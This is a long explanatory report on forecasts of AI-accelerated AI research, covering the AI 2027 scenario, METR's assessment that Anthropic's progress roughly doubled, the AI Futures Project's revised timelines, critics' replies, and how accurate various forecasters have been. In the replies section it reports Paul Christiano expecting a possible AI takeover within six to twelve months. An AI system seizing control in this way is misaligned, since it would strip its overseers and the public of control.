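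In AI 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress about four times as fast from March 2027, ten times as fast from June and fifty times as fast from September. If each rate holds for three months, OpenBrain makes 192 months (3 × 4 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 50), or 16 years, of ordinary algorithmic progress in the nine months before superintelligence. Without the speedup, growth in computing power would make up for some of that algorithmic progress. If it normally supplies half of all progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, reaching superintelligence would take a little over eight years. Someone who accepts the superhuman coder in March 2027 but doubts the speedup could therefore expect superintelligence no earlier than 2035.

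### The 2025 pilot survey

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 18 people how likely such a speedup was. Ten were superforecasters, and the other eight were experts with experience in machine learning research or AI forecasting.

The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018, which would be at least three times the earlier pace. No single benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts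 to judge the models' relative economic value.

This is harder to reach than a threefold multiplier in AI 2027, which applies only to algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual pace, tripling the overall rate of progress takes an algorithmic multiplier of five. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that multiplier between March and June 2027.

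The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much. They saw more potential in post-training, the improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concluded that seeing AI do this would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. But both groups would still give acceleration only about a one-in-five chance, even with an AI that already sounds close to AI 2027's superhuman researcher. Some of their doubt may be about the deadline. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to start by the beginning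 of 2027, so if the speedup began later, progress would have to run well above three times the old rate to make up for the slow start.

Few participants would have changed their minds because of superhuman scores on RE-Bench, since many already expected them by 2027. One called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario". Another doubted that the benchmark captured novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research. So at least some forecasters accepted something like AI 2027's coding milestone without expecting the events that follow it in the scenario. The groups differed more about what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

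The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even in forecasts that assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.

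There were few participants, and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians noticeably. METR also suspected that some participants had interpreted the definitions differently.

### LEAP's fourth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject in November and December 2025, this time asking the much larger LEAP panel about things that should change if AI speeds up AI development, such as coding scores, company valuations and hiring.

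The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% when the institute published the results. A reader pointed out that this was only 5 of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

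Most of the other forecasts look like ordinary growth. The median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17% a year. The top AI companies' value per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by 2030 and $32 million by 2040, which is less than 5% a year in the 2030s. People with at most a year's experience would still make up about 7% of new hires at big technology companies in 2040.

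Those numbers are hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion, since a company whose AIs did a year's research every week should be worth far more per employee. Yet the same median expert gave even odds that by the end of 2032 there would be three companies with five or fewer employees, each worth at least $10 billion. That is at least $2 billion per employee, or at least a hundred times the 2030 figure for the top AI companies. The panelists may have expected a few unusual companies in an otherwise familiar economy, or they may never have compared the two answers.

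### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added a measurement to these forecasts. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team was at the company between 12 August and 29 October, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR could not freely examine the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

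METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this conclusion to most of the staff who worked on the assessment, so it was not unanimous.

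The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

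The result also depends on whether models that Anthropic had not released are included. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026) replotted the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with the Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump plus a milder acceleration would leave less for AI assistance to explain. The newest models are also getting close to the top scores on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

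Readers can check little beyond the index. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The central estimate of "about twice" therefore depends partly on METR's judgement of unpublished data.

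Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. In August the company reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the company was less sure in a private version of that report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The uncertainty in this kind of measurement runs from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

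### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

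After the assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the speedup. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, so the company may have been getting the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If nostalgebraist is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration was a one-off gain from a new training method that other companies had already benefited from.

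Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepted that AI had contributed to the acceleration but put its share below 50%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers have more ideas has good reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli used a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computing power researchers use for experiments. In this model, doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of 1.46, so the extra labour accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR's point about training compute does not address this, because experiments use computing power too.

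*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reached a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI speeds up only the algorithmic part of progress, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiment compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guessed that the multiple was now about ten, as if each researcher did ten days' work every calendar day. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve.

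Those figures are far above what most careful observers had believed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speedup very unlikely, and said that believing in one would radically shorten the author's timelines. In July, Kwa (2026) had used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Colleagues at METR disagreed. Cotra's estimate also falls sharply if Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, since a doubling of both would then be enough.

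A controlled experiment could avoid some of these assumptions. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. But the pilot compared two models on a single task with an obvious score. It didn't measure the speedup from using AI over not using it, or the speedup in research where people must first decide what to try.

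### Twofold, threefold and fiftyfold

METR's twofold rate and the pilot survey's threefold acceleration measure different things, so reaching the first does not mean the second is two-thirds complete. The survey's acceleration must last two years and is measured against 2018–2024, while METR's baseline is 2024–2025. METR's figure comes from benchmark scores at one company, while the survey's definition depends on the models' economic value. If the two measures were interchangeable, a year at twice the old rate would supply two of the six years' progress the survey requires, and the following year would have to run at four times the old rate. This comparison makes the 20% and 8% forecasts look somewhat low, but it does not settle whether they are.

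The comparison with AI 2027 is closer. If, as before, algorithms normally supply half of all progress and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's central estimate corresponds to a multiplier of 2.6 over the year to October 2026. OpenBrain's multiplier in the scenario is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic would be ahead, by several months in Mowshowitz's view. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to multipliers from about 1.5 to 4.2, which OpenBrain reaches between early 2026 and just after March 2027. And if AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the central estimate corresponds to a multiplier below 2.

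AI 2027's later dates depend on the multiplier then rising from three to fifty within 2027, and a one-year average cannot show whether that will happen. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, sooner than the AI 2027 team had projected before bringing its dates forward that month. Cotra also reasoned that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at double the old rate, so progress would slow again if that help stopped growing.

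## The authors' later models and dates

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier from April 2026. METR's assessment led the team to move them much earlier in November 2026. The team explained each revision, so readers can trace most of the movement to particular changes in its models or data.

### The December 2025 model

The April 2025 models assumed a curve for how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The AI Futures Model, which replaced them in December, calculates the speedup by simulating an AI company whose computing power and staff grow. As the company's AI improves, it takes over more of the coding, so researchers can test ideas sooner and find better algorithms, which improve the AI further. The simulation continues through the automation of research taste to superintelligence, which the team had forecast separately in April.

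The model also requires a threshold for how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. In the first version, each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, that an Automated Coder would need, and the model extended METR's trend to that point. Kokotajlo chose three years of work and Lifland chose 125 years.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the April models had. The authors said this was mostly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The simpler April model, with Lifland's inputs and steady doublings, would have put the superhuman coder three years later if it had assumed that AI gave researchers no help.

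Lifland's required horizon had also grown, from ten years to 125. That adds 3.6 doublings, which would take 20 months if the doubling time stayed at 5.5 months, the figure he and Kokotajlo then favoured. The delay is shorter if doublings get faster, as both expected.

A physicist challenged that expectation in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post about the model. Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which a human and an AI both do better on a project the longer they work on it. The AI starts ahead but gains less from extra time, so the human eventually overtakes it. The AI's time horizon is the point where that happens. Once the AI gains as much from extra time as the human does, the human never overtakes it and the horizon is infinite. The physicist objected that performance levels off with time for any finite mind, and that an AI could be a superhuman coder with a horizon of about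 a month.

Kokotajlo thought the toy model still worked when performance levelled off, but he accepted that it was also reasonable to assume steady doublings and a lower requirement. The two views can give similar dates. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach a month of work in the summer of 2028, about when Kokotajlo had come to expect the Automated Coder.

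### How far the authors' own views moved

In January 2026 Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 and Lifland expected the superhuman coder in 2030. Their dates moved about two years later, while the model's moved three to five years later. Both had switched to an easier milestone, so the two-year figure understates the delay, probably by half a year or more in Lifland's case.

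Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published a clarification that January to make this point. In April 2025 Lifland had already added more than a year to his model's date because he expected the model to have missed things. The new model included some of those things, so he had less reason to change his own forecast than the change in the model suggests. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had made the adjustment, and that 2030 now looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028.

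One commenter still took the headline to be a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and lost some trust in the team's forecasting. Another reader asked whether the scenario's predictions for January 2027 had changed. Kokotajlo replied that things would probably take a few years longer than in the scenario, and that his and Lifland's medians were already later than 2027 when they published it.

### April 2026: faster doublings

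Three months later the AI Futures Project moved the dates earlier, with Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measure with a faster trend, and newly tested models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

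In a rough calculation that assumes steady doublings from 1.5 hours, the shorter doubling time matters more than the lower requirement. Reaching three years of work takes about 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year cuts another six months. The model's doublings get faster over time, so the actual shift was about a year and a half, rather than the 24 months calculated here.

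The team also pointed to commercial demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. That revenue is evidence that coding agents are useful, but it is only weak evidence of how close they are to replacing every engineer.

### August 2026: forecasting from uplift

By August the authors had become unhappy with relying on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. The authors added two other methods and gave most weight to the one that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

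The simple version extrapolates the uplift minus 1, which is the part that AI adds. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so it would make no sense to start doubling from there. The time to the Automated Coder is then:

months = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The uplift in excess of 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

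None of these inputs is easy to measure. A METR study had put the current uplift at 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4x. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which covered all AI research labour, not just coding.

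Kokotajlo also used the Anthropic surveys to estimate the doubling time. Reported uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part above 1x had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the latest survey followed the arrival of Mythos, which was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the trend was slower. He argued that staff probably exaggerate their uplift, but that this affects the estimated growth rate only if the exaggeration increases over time.

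The table shows when the formula reaches 20x from mid-August 2026 with other inputs.

| Current uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

The dates in opposite corners of the table are three years apart, and published evidence supports both the lowest and the highest uplift. The choice of target affects the date much less. The full model put the target at 32x in the median case, and Kokotajlo lowered it because a company can get coding done with AI in less efficient ways than its engineers use. Keeping 32x would delay the Automated Coder by only three and a half months. This low sensitivity to the target is the method's main advantage over using time horizons, where Kokotajlo and Lifland had disagreed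 about the target by a factor of about forty.

The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each author guessed what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

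Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. He chose the inputs before seeing the results, which reduces the risk of bias, but he chose all of them himself. The authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift results before setting his own inputs.

The final dates moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo used the model's date but moved it a month earlier, because progress so far, at about 75% of AI 2027's pace, pointed to mid-2027. Lifland set his date later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, though he adjusted it by less than in 2025. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70%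 to 60%.

### November 2026: a speedup the model had nearly ruled out

Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic upset these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's figures (1.9 times the old pace, with an 80% share for AI) that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They probably took 80% of the 0.9 increase, which is 0.72, and added it to the old rate of 1.

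Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This is unsurprising given his inputs. He started with a coding uplift of 2x in August and had the part above 1x double every five months, which gives about 2.5x by November. A 1.7x speedup in overall progress requires much more. If algorithms supply half of all progress, they have to improve 2.4 times as fast, and by Cotra's reasoning AI then has to multiply all research labour by nearly six.

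According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the team also used its model to roughly reproduce the course of AI 2027. The reproduction reached 1.7x around April 2027, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. That lead probably depends on a feature added in August, which makes the simulated company train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms. Without this delay, 1.7x corresponds to an algorithmic multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain passes that multiplier by January 2027, so Anthropic would be at most about two months ahead.

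The authors then forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Median or projected date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
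| Extend the uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

None of the first four methods accounts for automation speeding up progress further. The research-taste projection is a simplified version of the full model, and only one of its two dates allows for uncertainty about its settings. The second method uses a graph from Anthropic, which had proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to follow how much of AI research AI performs. The index method gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI was contributing almost nothing a year earlier. Much of the evidence for these projections comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four separate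 measurements would be.

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and because AI in the surviving runs already has better research taste. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste matched a typical human researcher's by September 2026. The authors also tried keeping only the runs with a 1.2x speedup in May. This gave a later date, because a speedup already that high in May must have grown more slowly than in most runs that reach 1.7x in November.

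Filtering is a reasonable way to use surprising evidence if the model's structure is right and only its settings were wrong. But fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's original runs pass the filter, and those runs have unusual combinations of settings. If the model failed because of something it leaves out, the remaining runs could reach 1.7x for the wrong reasons and predict poorly what happens next. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss, including changes to the model's structure, and reached no strong conclusion.

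All six authors nevertheless decided that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, so his date moved earlier by a year or more. Lifland's moved further, since in April he had put the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, in mid-2030, and his August date was only slightly earlier.

The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion. 凤凰网 reports that they also distinguished the 1.9x figure, which rests on a published trend, from the 80% and 1.7x figures, which have much less public evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together,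 so access to it would not have settled the question either.

### Replies to the November forecast

The most detailed objection came from the economist Tadepalli (2026), who in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* withdrew support for an earlier reading of METR's assessment, in which AI made each researcher seven times as fast. Seven times the speed is worth far more than seven times the staff, because people in large teams get in each other's way. Under Greenblatt's model of AI research, a speedup that large would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, and Tadepalli doubted that the company's researchers would agree.

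OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this corresponds to each researcher working only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. This probably understates AI's total effect, since it leaves out the help GPT-5.2 was already giving them. The figure could also be higher at Anthropic. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported through emoji reactions in informal Slack polls.

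Tadepalli also noted that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models had largely caught up on public benchmarks, although many people had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead because they had better internal models to help with their research. If AI assistance were now the main driver of progress, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli acknowledged that DeepMind may still lag in private, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

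In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) questioned whether benchmark progress carries over to real research. OpenAI and Google had released data on the length of internal tasks that their AI completes with 80% reliability. Naam estimated the same models' METR horizons from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

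A constant 33-fold gap would be five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam found that the gap had grown between June and October, which would mean a longer delay. Some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which had not released comparable data, may be further ahead. The objection is stronger against the dates the team gave in January and April 2026, which it derived directly from time horizons, than against those it gave in November.

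Other forecasters accepted the speedup but were less sure that an intelligence explosion would follow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. The explosion requires each improvement in AI to lead to a faster one, even without more computing power. Davidson thought METR's result ruled out the view that a fixed supply of computing power would make extra research labour nearly useless. But the shortage could still start to matter later, which Davidson had always considered more likely. Lifland and colleagues had cited Davidson's toy model in support of 2027, but that model gives superintelligence in about a year only if each improvement does lead to a faster one.

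Tadepalli made a related objection to the team's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, Tadepalli argued, but people with long timelines often accept that it will. They argue that AI would still lack the data to master other fields, and an assessment of one AI company has no bearing on that claim.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) came closer to the authors' forecast, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. The November forecast was therefore at the early end of informed opinion, but other people who follow the subject closely held similar views.

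### Towards FutureSearch and away again

In April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and FutureSearch's was November 2033. By January 2026, Lifland had moved his date to early 2032, which roughly halved the gap. His new date was for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, so his date for the superhuman coder would have been even closer to FutureSearch's. Kokotajlo had also moved his date later, but it was still about four years before FutureSearch's.

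In April 2026 Lifland returned to mid-2030, almost exactly where he had started, and Schwarz moved FutureSearch's date to 2031, leaving them about a year apart. By November the gap was around four years, wider than when AI 2027 came out. The authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while Schwarz's last date for the less capable superhuman coder was still 2031. Schwarz gave that date before METR published its assessment, so some of the new gap may come from differences in the evidence each side had seen.

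## Which forecasters have been more accurate so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, and AI 2027's central dates are still months away. But many of the same forecasters also made predictions about test scores, revenue and the economy that can now be checked. Most of them underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, and superforecasters were further off than AI experts. AI 2027 overestimated the speed of improvement, but by a smaller margin.

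### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The earliest scores come from the 2022 tournament, where 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
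| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought each of these outcomes less likely than not, but the experts' probabilities were two to four times as high. The four results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would give about 65 to 1. The expert figures probably come from few people, since only nine AI experts in the tournament gave a date for advanced AI.

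The experts did not have this advantage on other subjects. In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to move fast, which was right for AI.

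Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but even they did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

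The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of the various catastrophic risks by 2100. The comparison did not cover dates for AGI, but it is a reason not to assume that whoever forecast 2024 best must also be right about 2050.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

People who followed AI closely did much better on 2025. Around the start of that year, 421 of them took a forecasting survey run by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their views were fairly close to AI 2027's. Epoch AI reviewed the results in collaboration with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

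| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters slightly overestimated the score on SWE-bench and underestimated the scores on OSWorld and Cybench. Some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, which tests hacking, because those scores would attract scrutiny.

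Some of these forecasts were easier to make than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and several weeks after the survey opened, the organisers updated the figures they showed respondents. Anyone who answered after that update had much less progress left to predict. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

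The LEAP panel did worse. Soon after its survey closed, a model scored 33% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, years earlier than the panel's median expert had forecast. Todd, who sits on the panel, was more optimistic and forecast 23% by the end of 2026. He now says the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%. If that score, like the 33%, was on a set of 15 problems, AI solved eight instead of five. By either score, AI passed Todd's forecast a year early.

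FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the two groups. The AI Digest's respondents expected AI to score 40% by the end of 2025, and it did. Todd, who answered months later and was again more bullish than most of the panel, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. On this benchmark, a group with short AGI timelines was much more accurate than a panel chosen for expertise and forecasting skill.

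In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the panel's time-horizon forecasts for the end of the year looked too low before the survey closed. By then, Mythos had passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and come close to the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. Todd had forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and thought in October that this was on track.

Few forecasters expected AI to solve major open problems in mathematics as soon as it did. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.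 Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and both probably apply to many other people. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI stayed on the new trend. He also misjudged how scores grow. An increase from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the next doublings take the score to 8% and 16%. A forecaster who instead adds another two points for the following year will predict a score that is far too low.

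According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the 18 months to October 2026, and AI experts did better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well. The comparison with company leaders is looser than the others because they mostly make public remarks, while panelists have to commit to a number. It also covers only the near future, so we can't use it to judge how much to discount a leader's prediction about AGI.

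### Revenue, jobs and public attention

Even the enthusiasts underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest's median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. Revenue is some evidence that AI is useful as well as good at tests, because customers have to find it worth paying for.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion, a figure that included an old number for OpenAI. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

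Superforecasters' predictions for 2026 were also too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by December, but Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. He thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

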